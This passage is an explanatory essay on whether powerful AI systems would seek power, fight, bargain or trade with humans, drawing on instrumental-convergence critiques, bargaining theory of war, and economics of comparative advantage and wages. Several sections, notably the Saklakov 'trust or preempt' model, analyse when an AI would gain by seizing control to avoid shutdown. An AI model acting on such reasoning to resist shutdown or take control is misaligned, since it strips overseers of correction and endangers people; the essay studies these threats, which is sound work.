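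Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, a hunting game in which both agents earned more reward if they were close together when one of them caught the prey. Press coverage at the time took the Gathering result as a sign that smarter machines would be nastier. The greater capacity seems to have helped the agents learn whichever behaviour was harder to learn and brought more reward, which was fighting in Gathering and teamwork in Wolfpack.

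In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Julien Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) gave larger groups of agents a supply of apples that would not grow back if picked clean. The agents at first exhausted the supply, but with more training they learned to use their beams to keep others away, which let the apples recover. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Edward Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) found that agents in similar games cooperated more when their rewards also included a penalty for unequal takings. These agents are simple by present standards, and tests on language models are better evidence about current systems, but Gathering is still a clear example of agents attacking only when they gain something by it.

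### Which step the critics reject

Several philosophers have examined the argument that runs from convergence to disaster. They object to different steps in it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the argument moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will do. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He separates three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Arguments for catastrophe require the third claim, and he thinks the usual arguments support only weaker ones.

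Thorstad is right that these are separate claims, but his bank example depends on his scruples. Those scruples are further goals, or a positive concern weight, and an agent without them would need some other reason to leave the bank alone, such as the risk of getting caught. His objection therefore depends on what values AI systems will have, and he is fairly optimistic about that. When he gave the language model GPT-4o the single aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model can recognise the right answer, but it takes other tests to show whether a system acts on that answer when it has a task to finish.

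Thorstad also objects to the way Turner and colleagues' theorems count states. Thorstad's example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. In the earlier example with two rooms, staying on was best in two shuffles out of three. If ten Dreamland states replace shutdown, Dreamland is best in ten out of twelve. If the theorems predict behaviour, developers could make AI safe by offering it Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is just shutdown with more states, counting states is not a good guide to what agents want.

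This is a serious problem for the counting argument. The best reply relies on a particular goal instead of counting. Russell's coffee robot has a reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland because neither contains any coffee, however many states each is divided into. But this reply applies only to goals that the agent must keep running to achieve, and someone has to show that trained systems will have such goals.

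Training also differs from shuffling. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he doesn't think he came close to having the opposite preference just because it can be written down. Developers don't pick goals at random either. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but replied that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. No theorem about shuffling can prove this, because it is a claim about how difficult the engineering is.

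In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are selected at random. He finds that such an agent would still lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. He denies that these tendencies add up to a strong general drive for power. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might even close off options, since it could leave fewer agents to interact with.

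That last point counts more against exterminating people than against controlling them. Someone who seizes a town's water supply can still trade and talk with the townspeople, and can also decide whether they drink. A preference for keeping options open may therefore protect people's lives but not their freedom. Gallow's more general point is harder to answer, because a slight tendency among randomly chosen goals is weak evidence about any particular agent.

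Gallow accepts goal preservation, an item on Bostrom's list that others reject. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality gives an agent no reason to preserve its goals, because an agent that has abandoned a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has, and so has made no mistake. But a paperclip maker that expects somebody to reprogram it tomorrow still wants paperclips today, and it can already predict that the change will mean fewer of them.

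Most versions of the argument take for granted what it means for resources to *promote* a goal. Nathaniel Sharadin questions this in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He considers accounts of promotion based on probability and on how well an action fits the goal, and argues that neither kind can support the dangerous form of instrumental convergence. One way to avoid the difficulty is to drop the word and compare how much an agent can expect to achieve with and without the resource, as the formal models do, but this assumes that agents choose whatever maximises their expected value.

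Tarsney makes that assumption openly, though he is sceptical of the arguments that every highly optimised agent must behave this way. He is the most sympathetic of the four philosophers to the claim that power is useful for most goals, and he proves that it holds on several definitions. But he rejects the idea that one can always rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

Suppose one course of study would let you become a doctor or a nurse, and another a painter or a sculptor. Neither set of careers includes the other, so nobody can say which course gives you more power without knowing something about what you want. A course that left all four careers open would be at least as good as either, whatever you wanted. When neither set of options includes the other, convergence may predict nothing about which an agent will choose.

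Tarsney thinks the predictions improve when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that controlled everything could bring about any outcome it could have reached with less control, including one in which it shares. Total control is therefore better than partial control for almost any goal, provided that the agent gives up little to get it and doesn't object to taking it. An agent choosing between two data centres of the same size may have no such general reason to prefer either, and the convergence thesis does little to help predict which it will take.

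## Why might a bargain fail to protect the weaker side?

A strong agent that wants what a weaker one has does not need to fight for it. Like the two farmers with their river, both would do better to agree on a split. Political scientists have studied such deals mainly between states, and they ask why states ever fail to make one. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) pointed out that even the winner of a war would have done better to get the same result without fighting. He argued that an explanation of war has to show what kept the two sides from a settlement they both preferred, as well as why fighting looked attractive.

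### What each side can hold out for

Suppose a stronger side, A, and a weaker side, B, dispute something worth 1 that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and A wins with probability p. Fighting costs A cA and costs B cB. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) write each side's expected payoff from war as its chance of winning minus its costs in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal theory. The payoff is p − cA for A and 1 − p − cB for B.

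B will turn down any share smaller than 1 − p − cB, because it could expect more from fighting. A will not settle for less than p − cA, so the most it will leave for B is 1 − (p − cA). In any peaceful deal, B therefore gets between

1 − p − cB and 1 − p + cA

These are the limits of the *bargaining range*, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. The range is cA + cB wide, so a deal exists whenever fighting costs either side anything.

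Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning a fight, and fighting would do each side damage equal to 0.1 of what is at stake. A bargain that both sides would accept instead of fighting gives B between 0.3 and 0.5 of the stakes. If A's chance of winning is 0.99 and its damage is 0.01, B gets at most 0.02, and it may get nothing if its own damage is 0.01 or more.

B's share within the range depends on how the two sides bargain. If A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will offer the smallest share that B would accept, which is 0.3 in the first case. The more B would lose in a war, the less A has to offer. The largest share B can get rises only if A would lose more in a war.

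The weaker side may also have to give up much of what it already holds. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that when both sides know the odds of winning and what each would lose by fighting, a side that is content with what it has will always concede enough to prevent a discontented rival from attacking, however much that is. Suppose B holds half of the territory, A would win a war 90 per cent of the time, and war would destroy a tenth of the territory's value. A can expect 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from fighting, so B has to let A have 0.81. B keeps 0.19, which is more than the 0.09 it could expect from a war, but it has lost most of its land without one.

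A peaceful bargain can leave the weaker side with too little to live on. In the case where B gets at most 0.02, suppose its people need 0.05 to survive. They will starve if they accept 0.02, so they may prefer to fight for a 1 per cent chance of winning. But A has no reason to raise its offer, because fighting gives it 0.98 and conceding 0.05 would leave it with 0.95. B gets enough to live on only if it can do at least 0.04 of damage to A in a war. Its chance of victory adds the other 0.01 to the share it can demand.

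### Hobbes's equals and Hume's weaker creatures

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes traced conflict to people's rough equality. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others, so everyone has some hope of getting what they want. Two people who want the same thing but cannot both have it become enemies.

Hobbes didn't think most people want to fight. Baliga and Sjöström quote his remark that even if the wicked were fewer than the righteous, people could not tell the two apart and would have to suspect everyone. They turn this into a model they call the *Hobbesian trap*.

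Suppose two equally strong sides each hold half of something worth 1. A side that attacks while the other holds back wins 80 per cent of the time, and each side loses 0.2 in a war. Each side also has a reluctance to attack, known only to itself, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.09 and 0.29. Attacking a peaceful neighbour is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, minus the attacker's reluctance, while peace is worth 0.5. So a side with a reluctance below 0.1, which is only one side in twenty, attacks whatever it expects the other to do.

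But each side knows that its neighbour may be that one in twenty. A side that holds back and gets attacked ends up with nothing on average (0.2 − 0.2), so even this small risk leads another one in twenty to attack as a precaution. That raises the risk to 10 per cent, which leads another twentieth to attack, and so on until everyone attacks. Every side would have preferred mutual peace to this war.

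The trap is closely related to the *security dilemma*, in which the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other less safe. Missiles built for defence look much like missiles built for attack. Baliga and Sjöström describe how a side might break the spiral by visibly not mobilising, which is worth the risk if determined attackers are rare enough. Fearon objects that the security dilemma alone doesn't explain war, because it doesn't explain why the two frightened sides can't negotiate. The trap above meets his objection only because the sides have to choose before they can make a binding agreement.

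A side that cannot hurt its neighbour avoids this trap, because nobody attacks it out of fear, but it also has nothing to bargain with. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us and they could own nothing that we wanted to take. In the formula, p is 1 and cA is 0, so the weaker side's share is at most zero.

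Hume thought that rules of justice exist because they are useful to people who need each other's restraint. Many philosophers reject this and hold that the weak have rights whether or not they can defend them. They may well be right, but a right that A doesn't care about and nobody enforces doesn't change A's payoffs in the bargaining model. Hume's "gentle usage" depends on the stronger side having a positive concern weight. An indifferent agent with nothing to fear has neither of the reasons for restraint that Hume mentions.

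### When the weaker side does better than expected

So far p has been fixed, but each side can affect its chances by deciding how much effort to put into fighting. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1991) found, in *The Paradox of Power*, that poorer contenders often end up relatively better off than they started. His model uses a *contest function*, which turns the two sides' fighting efforts, FA and FB, into shares of the prize:

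A's share = FA^m / (FA^m + FB^m)

The number m measures how decisive the contest is. When m is 1, a side that puts in twice as much effort as its opponent gets twice as large a share. When m is higher, the same lead in effort brings a larger share.

In a simple version of the model, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pot, which they split according to the contest function. If A has 60 units of resources, B has 40 and m is 1, each side's best choice is to put 25 into fighting. Together they produce 50 and get 25 each, even though A started with more resources.

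B, the weaker side, does well because it gains more from a unit of effort spent fighting than from one spent producing. It has to share anything extra it produces with A, while fighting harder gets it a larger share of the total output, most of which comes from A. A loses more by moving its people out of production, so it doesn't use its full strength.

The effect is more striking when A has 99 units and B has 1. B now puts its single unit into fighting, and A responds with whatever effort suits it best.

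| Decisiveness (m) | A's fighting effort | Common pot | What B ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| 2 | about 5.7 | about 93 | about 2.8 |
| 4 | about 3.3 | about 96 | about 0.8 |

B starts with 1 unit and ends with 9 when m is 1, but ends with less than it started with when m is 4. Hirshleifer's paradox therefore holds best where fighting settles a dispute only gradually, as in a strike or a long guerrilla war, and fails where a modest lead brings total victory.

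The table also assumes that a unit of B's effort does as much as a unit of A's. If each unit of A's effort counts for a hundred of B's, then even with m at 1, B gets only about 0.99, and A needs less than one unit of effort for fighting. Ants in the path of a bulldozer are the extreme case. In this model, having inferior weapons is a greater handicap than being poor. B's gains also depend on taking part of what A produces. A group that could not reach A's output, or that had to spend all its effort growing its own food, would not gain this way.

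### Promises that a stronger side will not keep

In Powell's appeasement example, the weaker side gave up most of its land and kept the peace. He thinks the example fits some historical cases badly, such as Britain in the 1930s. British leaders were unsure what Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions, but they became more willing to fight as they grew surer of his aims. If missing information had been the only problem, learning more should have helped them find a deal.

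Powell and Fearon both point to the *commitment problem*, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later. The problem arises easily when power is shifting.

Suppose two sides divide something worth 1 this year and something worth 1 next year. One side is declining. If it attacks now, it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, it loses 0.1 in the fighting, and the winner takes everything in both years. It can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.30.

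If the declining side waits, its rival will have a 95 per cent chance of winning a war next year, at a cost to the rival of only 0.05. By the earlier formula, the declining side could then get at most 1 − 0.95 + 0.05 = 0.10. Even if the rising side gives up everything this year, the declining side gets at most 1.10 from peace, so it attacks.

Both sides would prefer another arrangement, in which the rising side hands over all of this year's prize and promises 0.35 of next year's. The declining side would get 1.35 instead of 1.30. If the rising side would also lose 0.1 in a war, it would get 0.65 from this arrangement instead of the 0.50 it could expect from fighting now. But next year it could keep at least 0.90, and nobody could make it hand over the 0.35. Both sides can see this coming, so the declining side can't rely on the promise today.

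The declining side attacks because its rival can't commit now to how it will act once it is stronger. It attacks without hatred or provocation, and without misjudging the odds. In this case the side that is weaker now is attacked for the strength it will have later, and it would be safer if it could make itself permanently weak.

Whether the declining side attacks depends on the size and speed of the shift. If it could still expect 0.40 next year, peace could give it up to 1.40, so it would have no reason to attack. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, observe that economic shifts large and rapid enough to cause this kind of war are exceedingly rare between states. Baliga and Sjöström show, in a model with no final year, that patience makes the problem worse. The more the two sides care about the distant future, the less it matters what the rising side can hand over today.

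Powell argues that surprise attacks have the same structure. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain his reasoning, when striking first brings a big advantage, a side that holds back lets its opponent have that advantage, which amounts to a large and rapid shift in power.

A concession can also shift power toward the side that receives it. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave, but they came back. In one of their examples, two sides divide a total of 1, each side loses 0.1 if they fight, and the poorer side's chance of winning is 0.5 plus 0.4 times the share it holds. If the poorer side holds 0.1, the richer side can expect 0.36 from war, so it would let the poorer side have up to 0.64 in exchange for peace. But with 0.64, the poorer side could expect about 0.66 from fighting, so it would attack anyway. It would need at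 least two thirds to keep the peace, which is more than the richer side will give.

If power changes smoothly with wealth and the sides can keep short-term agreements, a series of small concessions may prevent war. But each concession weakens the side that makes it.

Powell describes another way a bargain can fail, even without a shift in power. Deterring a rival may require an army for as long as the rival exists, and destroying the rival may take fewer resources. If deterring it takes 0.02 units of resources a year and destroying it takes 0.3, destroying it uses less in total after fifteen years. Soares similarly suggests that a superintelligence would find it easier to kill people than to watch them. The weaker side would gladly disarm to survive, but it would have to prove that it had disarmed and would stay disarmed. A weak side that can still do some harm is in more danger when this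 is harder to prove.

### War between humans and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. He doesn't assume that they form a state, since they might fight something like a civil war inside human countries. He thinks war is a serious risk because three conditions that usually help human rivals keep the peace may be missing.

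The two sides first have to agree roughly on who would win a war. Suppose they are dividing something worth 1, and a war would leave each side 0.1 worse off. The AI systems think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, while humans think that chance is 40 per cent. The AI systems will then hold out for at least 0.6 and the humans for at least 0.5, which adds up to more than there is to divide. In general, no deal is possible when each side is optimistic about its own chances and their estimates differ by more than the combined losses from fighting.

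Goldstein gives many reasons to expect humans and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war between them. Scores on multiple-choice tests don't translate into chances of victory, nobody has fought this kind of war before, and a weapon that works on people may do nothing to software. Two sides can be equally uncertain and still agree, but Goldstein argues that humans and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently, that people may be slow to accept that AI systems are agents at all, and that either side may bluff.

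Bluffing is hard to eliminate from negotiations. A strong side will want a larger share, so a weak side gains by pretending to be strong. Only a real risk that large demands will lead to war discourages this. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if strength is private and uncertain enough, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. For example, if each side's hidden strength can move the odds by up to 40 percentage points and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, war breaks out at least a quarter of the time. Disagreement about the odds creates this danger, even when everyone knows which side is stronger.

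Goldstein's second condition is a stable balance of power, which AI development could upset. AI systems have improved as developers used more data and computing power, and they may help to design their successors. Two likely subjects of negotiation would also shift power. Letting an AI system improve itself would make it stronger, and getting it to accept an off switch would make it weaker, so a compromise on either could fall into Ethelred's trap. Monteiro and Debs's point that large, rapid shifts in power are rare is less reassuring here, because AI systems, unlike states, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly when developers train a larger model.

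The third condition concerns how far a war spreads once it has begun. Enemies often limit a war by stopping at a *focal point*, an obvious line that each expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein gives a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, holding back makes sense only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. A clear line makes that belief easier to hold.

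Limits such as sparing cities and civilians tend to work when both sides have something similar to lose. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be in human cities. AI systems trained on human writing would know where people usually set these limits, a point Goldstein gives little weight. But knowing that humans want to protect their civilians doesn't give AI systems a reason to spare them if humans have nothing comparable to spare in return. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems something similar to lose, for instance a territory such as Antarctica, and also recommends limiting how quickly their capabilities grow.

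Goldstein excludes AI systems that are far more powerful than humanity. He writes that the theory of war does not apply to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power widens. In that case, the bargaining formula still implies that the weaker side can demand almost nothing. He describes human-level power as a wide middle range, but AI systems might pass through it quickly. Rapid growth, which makes war more likely in his account, would also bring them sooner to a point where they did not need to bargain.

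### Trust or preempt

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI system would do better by taking control than by cooperating. In his model, the system earns a reward of 1 for every step it runs, but humans may shut it down for good at any step. It can instead seize control, taking a one-time penalty C, and then run forever.

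If a system faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at each step and values each step's reward 1 per cent less than the one before, cooperating is worth about 50 and seizing control is worth 99 − C. The system therefore gains by seizing control if C is less than about 49. If the discount and the chance of shutdown are both 10 per cent, it gains only if C is less than about 3.7. As with Russell's coffee robot, the incentive to seize control comes from having a lot of future reward to lose.

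Saklakov then lets the humans respond. They can trust the system or preempt it by shutting it down, and the system can cooperate or fight.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trust | Both do well | Catastrophe for humans, and the AI gets the value of taking control |
| Humans preempt | Humans lose a useful system, and the AI gets nothing | Both do badly |

If the system would lose by fighting humans who trust it, trust and cooperation can be stable, since neither side gains by changing its choice alone. If it would gain by fighting, trust can't last, because the humans expect an attack and preempt it, and the system expects that and fights. Saklakov claims that peace also fails when the system would neither gain nor lose by fighting, but his informal proof doesn't establish this. An indifferent system has no reason to stop cooperating, so peace is fragile but possible.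 Even when the system would lose by fighting, peace isn't guaranteed, because humans who wrongly suspect it may still shut it down.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that seizing control always succeeds, which gives the system far more power than Goldstein has in mind. If seizing control succeeded only half the time and failure left the system with nothing, it would be worth at most 49.5 in the first example, slightly less than cooperating. A system in that position would do better to wait, at least until it grew stronger.

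In Saklakov's game, the chance of shutdown stays at 1 per cent even when the humans trust the system. If trusting it meant never shutting it down, cooperation would be worth 100 to the system and seizing control no more than 99, so it would have no reason to fight. The conflict therefore comes from the humans keeping the ability to change their minds. They have good reason to keep it, because they can't be sure what the system wants. But this gives them a commitment problem of their own, since they could later break even a sincere promise not to shut the system down.

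### Would legal rights help?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that humans and AI systems with conflicting goals by default face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by disabling the other whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace. They propose giving AI systems the legal right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. They think a right not to be harmed would do little on its own, because it gives neither side much to lose. Economic rights would let the two sides make many small exchanges, and the expected gains from future exchanges would give both a reason not to fight.

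In the two-year example, the declining side expected 1.30 from war and at most 1.10 from peace. It would no longer attack if peace also brought it more than 0.20 from trade that a war would destroy. The proposal doesn't require either side to like or trust the other. Humans could begin with small contracts and stop if they went badly.

A bargain might fail because an AI system can spend its money on computing power, staff and lawyers. The payments that give it an incentive not to fight would then also improve its chances in a fight, as Ethelred's silver did for the Danes. Governments could cap what AI systems own, but a cap would also weaken their reason to keep the peace by limiting what they could lose.

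A bargain may fail to protect the weaker side because no one can enforce it against the stronger side. A company respects a contract partly because a court can seize its assets, with the backing of a state much stronger than the company. As long as humans are stronger, AI systems have to rely on human courts to honour their rights, and a legislature that feared them could quickly cancel those rights. A constitution or a long record of fair judgments might make that less likely. If AI systems become much stronger, humans will need the protection, and the courts may no longer be able to provide it. If they can't, humans will keep their property only as long as the AI systems gain more by trading with them than by taking what they own.

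## Would the stronger agent gain more by trading?

An AI system too strong to need a bargain with people might still want to buy things from them. The usual objection is that people don't trade with ants, which implies that ants have nothing we want, or nothing we couldn't simply take. In *We don't trade with ants*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) thinks that implication is broadly wrong, because most of what ants could offer us is work, and we can't get work out of ants by killing them.

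She roughly estimated what the work would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs about 2 kilograms of food a day, or roughly $3 worth of sugar. She raised this to $5 because foraging ants usually collect more than they eat. To estimate the value of the work, she started with how fast meat ants strip a carcass. A colony that clears a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, and she guessed that a small cafeteria drops about 50 grams of crumbs. The colony could therefore clean the floor for $5 a day, while light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour. Ants would have a bigger advantage inside pipes or on the outside of skyscrapers.

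Grace concludes that we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them. A tiny vocabulary would be enough to start. If ants understood that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen and be killed for staying, both sides would gain. She grants that ants may also be unable to grasp the concept of a deal or remember a promise for five minutes. But AI systems can talk to us, so the main obstacle to our trading with ants wouldn't prevent them from trading with us.

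One of her reservations is that ants can do things people can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything people do, which would make us less useful to them than talking ants would be to us. She also accepts that a creature nobody can communicate with is useless in practice, so our treatment of ants may still be a fair guide to how powerful agents treat those they have no use for.

Communication may not be enough for trade, either. We communicate fairly well with dogs and horses, but we mostly own them instead of trading with them, and over many generations we bred wolves into animals that do as we ask. If somebody built a machine that cleaned the cafeteria for $1 a day, the ants would lose the job no matter how well they could communicate.

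### Hamburgers and cat videos

An agent that is worse at everything can still trade. A party has a *comparative advantage* in a task if it gives up less of other things to do it than the other party would, even if the other party does every task better. In an example from the online essay *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person and an AI both want hamburgers and cat videos, and making either takes energy, measured in joules.

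| | Energy per hamburger | Energy per video | Hamburgers given up per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules | 1 |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules | 4 |

The AI is far better at both tasks, but the person gives up only one hamburger to make a video, while the AI gives up four. Both therefore benefit if the person trades a video for more than one hamburger and fewer than four. If they trade a video for two hamburgers, the person uses 10,000 joules to make the video and gets hamburgers that would have taken 20,000. The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20. If the AI became a thousand times better at both tasks, it would still give up four hamburgers to make a video, and both sides could still gain from trading.

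In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) applies this idea to employment. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 an hour. Using the computing power for medicine means giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so it should be used for engineering and the human should treat the patient.

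The argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people, and Smith thinks computing power could be that limit. He doesn't think building more computers would remove it, because a richer society would also find more valuable things for them to do. Steve Newman objected in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* that the model relies on simplifying assumptions that don't hold in conditions so different from the ones economists built it for.

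### A wage too low to live on

Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade would benefit both sides, but not that the weaker side can live on what it earns. Suppose the person owns no energy and has to buy the 10,000 joules they use to make each video. The AI can make a video for 20 joules, so it will never give more than that for one. The person's earnings therefore cover at most 0.2 per cent of the energy they need. If that energy is their food, they will starve, even though they still have a comparative advantage in making videos.

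Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds a similar limit in a model of a whole economy, where wages end up equal to the value that the computing power needed for the same work could produce elsewhere. Smith's doctor produces $200 an hour, so nobody will pay her more than that. If the land and energy she needs cost $250 for each hour she works, she can't support herself.

Smith recognises this danger. Computers and people both use energy, and the owners of AI might push up its price until people couldn't afford food. He points to the cash crops thought to have worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s, when local resources were sold to richer people far away. He expects most governments to step in before food becomes unaffordable, and thinks the enormous expense of chip factories may limit AI before energy does. In a note to the 2026 repost of his essay, he favours laws to stop data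 centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains how scarce land could push wages down. He considers AI that can replace people in all work, so that each new AI adds to the supply of labour. Total output is

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and W is land. The exponents are positive and add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output.

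Suppose c is 0.2, and labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays fixed. Output grows only about 250-fold, so the wage falls to about a quarter of what it was. If technology also becomes four times as productive, the wage returns to roughly its old level. But better technology raises the rent on land in the same proportion, so an hour's work buys only a thousandth as much land as before, however productive technology becomes. People who rely on farmland for food would then struggle to afford it unless farming came to need much less land.

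When all workers are human, wages can't stay below the price of food for long, because workers die and labour becomes scarcer, which raises wages. Barnett points out that AI removes this floor. If an AI needs less energy than a person, its owner can keep running it at a wage on which the person would starve. He guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He thinks faster innovation might keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Even 1 per cent growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

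Low wages need not mean poverty, but they make what people own matter more than the work they can do. The person with 10,000 joules could sell the energy instead of using it to make a video. The AI could use it to make 2,000 hamburgers, so if it handed over 1 per cent of them, the person would get 20 instead of two. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people also earn income from investments.

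### What happened to the horses

Horses had a comparative advantage too, and *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how they survived earlier waves of new technology. In early 1830, twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester. By 1833, competition from the railway had left only one. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

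The internal combustion engine was different because it could eventually replace horses in almost all their work. The number of horses in the United States had fallen 70 per cent from its peak by 1950 and 85 per cent by 1960. The change was slow, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. Partly out of affection, farmers didn't simply slaughter the animals they no longer needed. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only 6 per cent went to federally inspected slaughterhouses.

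The essay gives an example of how comparative advantage can fail to save a horse. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. Ploughing an acre means giving up 5 ton-miles with the horse and 10 with the tractor, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. If a farmer who owns both has three acres to plough, the horse should plough one so the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles.

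Suppose a horse's hauling earns the farmer $1 a day. If its feed, stabling and care cost $1.20 a day, the farmer does better without it. Cheaper feed reduced the cost of keeping horses for a while (the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930), but shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's own time probably didn't get cheaper by as much.

Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives two reasons to doubt that AI will replace people as engines replaced horses. People can use machines to become more productive, as a farmer does with a tractor, but horses can't. He also thinks engines were better than horses by about the same factor at every task, whereas AI may do the work of a thousand programmers but only two economists, and such differences leave people something to specialise in. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* gives the example of radiologists, who still talk to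 patients and judge whether an abnormality needs treatment, even though algorithms can surpass them at reading chest X-rays.

Tabarrok's critics doubt that engines were better than horses by the same margin at everything. Horses can reproduce, find their own food and recover from injuries, and engines replaced them anyway, because factories could make as many engines as people would buy. Copying an AI would be easier still. One critic estimated that it takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce a human worker, and about 20 minutes to start up another AI. Another supposed that a person needs 100 watts to stay alive and an AI that does every job better needs 10. An employer with the energy to support one person could then run ten AIs instead. If AI reaches that level, uneven abilities won't do much to keep wages up, though they may help for a long time before then.

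People differ from horses more clearly in what they can own and do together. A person with shares in an AI company gains when AI replaces workers, whereas a horse had no claim on the tractor's earnings. Someone with no shares or land can still vote to tax those who have them. People can also organise to limit how much energy data centres use, or to reserve some jobs for humans. But a strike has little force once the employer can replace the strikers. Tabarrok also assumes that people will go on owning the AIs, while Smith worries that AI systems might one day successfully demand to own themselves. People who lost both their property and their political power would be much more like the horses.

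### When taking pays better

Trade also depends on each side being able to refuse a deal and keep what it has. In the hamburger example, the AI would rather trade than leave the person alone, but it would gain far more by taking the person's energy. The person uses 10,000 joules to make one video, and the AI could make 500 with the same energy.

Suppose the person has a million joules and sells the AI 100 videos at two hamburgers each. The AI saves 1,000 joules by trading, but would gain a million by seizing the energy. If a failed attempt only ended the trade, the AI would do better to attempt the seizure whenever its chance of success was above one in a thousand.

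Countries rarely face a choice this lopsided, because they are seldom far ahead of their neighbours at everything, and because war damages the people and infrastructure that make up much of what a conqueror would want. *AGI and war* uses a similar point to answer Garett Jones, who had suggested that AI would trade with us because powerful people today trade with powerless ones. The essay observes that most of the value of production today goes to people, so killing them would destroy most of what a conqueror could gain. An AI that could do their work itself would lose much less by killing them.

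Dealing with people may also take more effort than it saves. The AI saves 10 joules on each video, so if it uses more than that explaining what it wants, waiting for the result and checking it, it should make the video itself. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person could do nearly three years' worth of human thinking while waiting a day for an answer. If one deal in a hundred also led to sabotage that did 1,000 joules of damage, the average loss would be 10 joules a deal, which would cancel the saving.

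### A better trading partner

Soares argues that a capable enough AI wouldn't keep people as trading partners even if they did good work at a low price. He thinks people keep cows partly because we can't yet turn the same material into something more useful, and suggests that cow numbers may collapse once laboratories can grow meat. In the same way, an AI would stop trading with you once it could "rearrange your atoms into an even better trading partner", or into a machine that needs no payment. Comparative advantage doesn't answer this argument, because it describes how two given parties should divide up their work, which leaves open whether the stronger one should keep the other.

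The replacement has to be worth the effort of making it. Suppose the person uses 10,000 joules a day, and it takes 10 million joules to get rid of the person and build a machine to use that energy instead. The AI would recover the 10 million joules in 1,000 days, so it would replace the person if it had plans for the next century, but not if it had to finish its work next month.

It may take a long time for any AI to reach this point, if physics allows it at all, and people would still be useful until then. But the AI could replace a person with a robot made of ordinary metal, without rearranging the person's atoms. It would have more use for the person's land and energy than for their body, and it could buy those if it couldn't safely take them.

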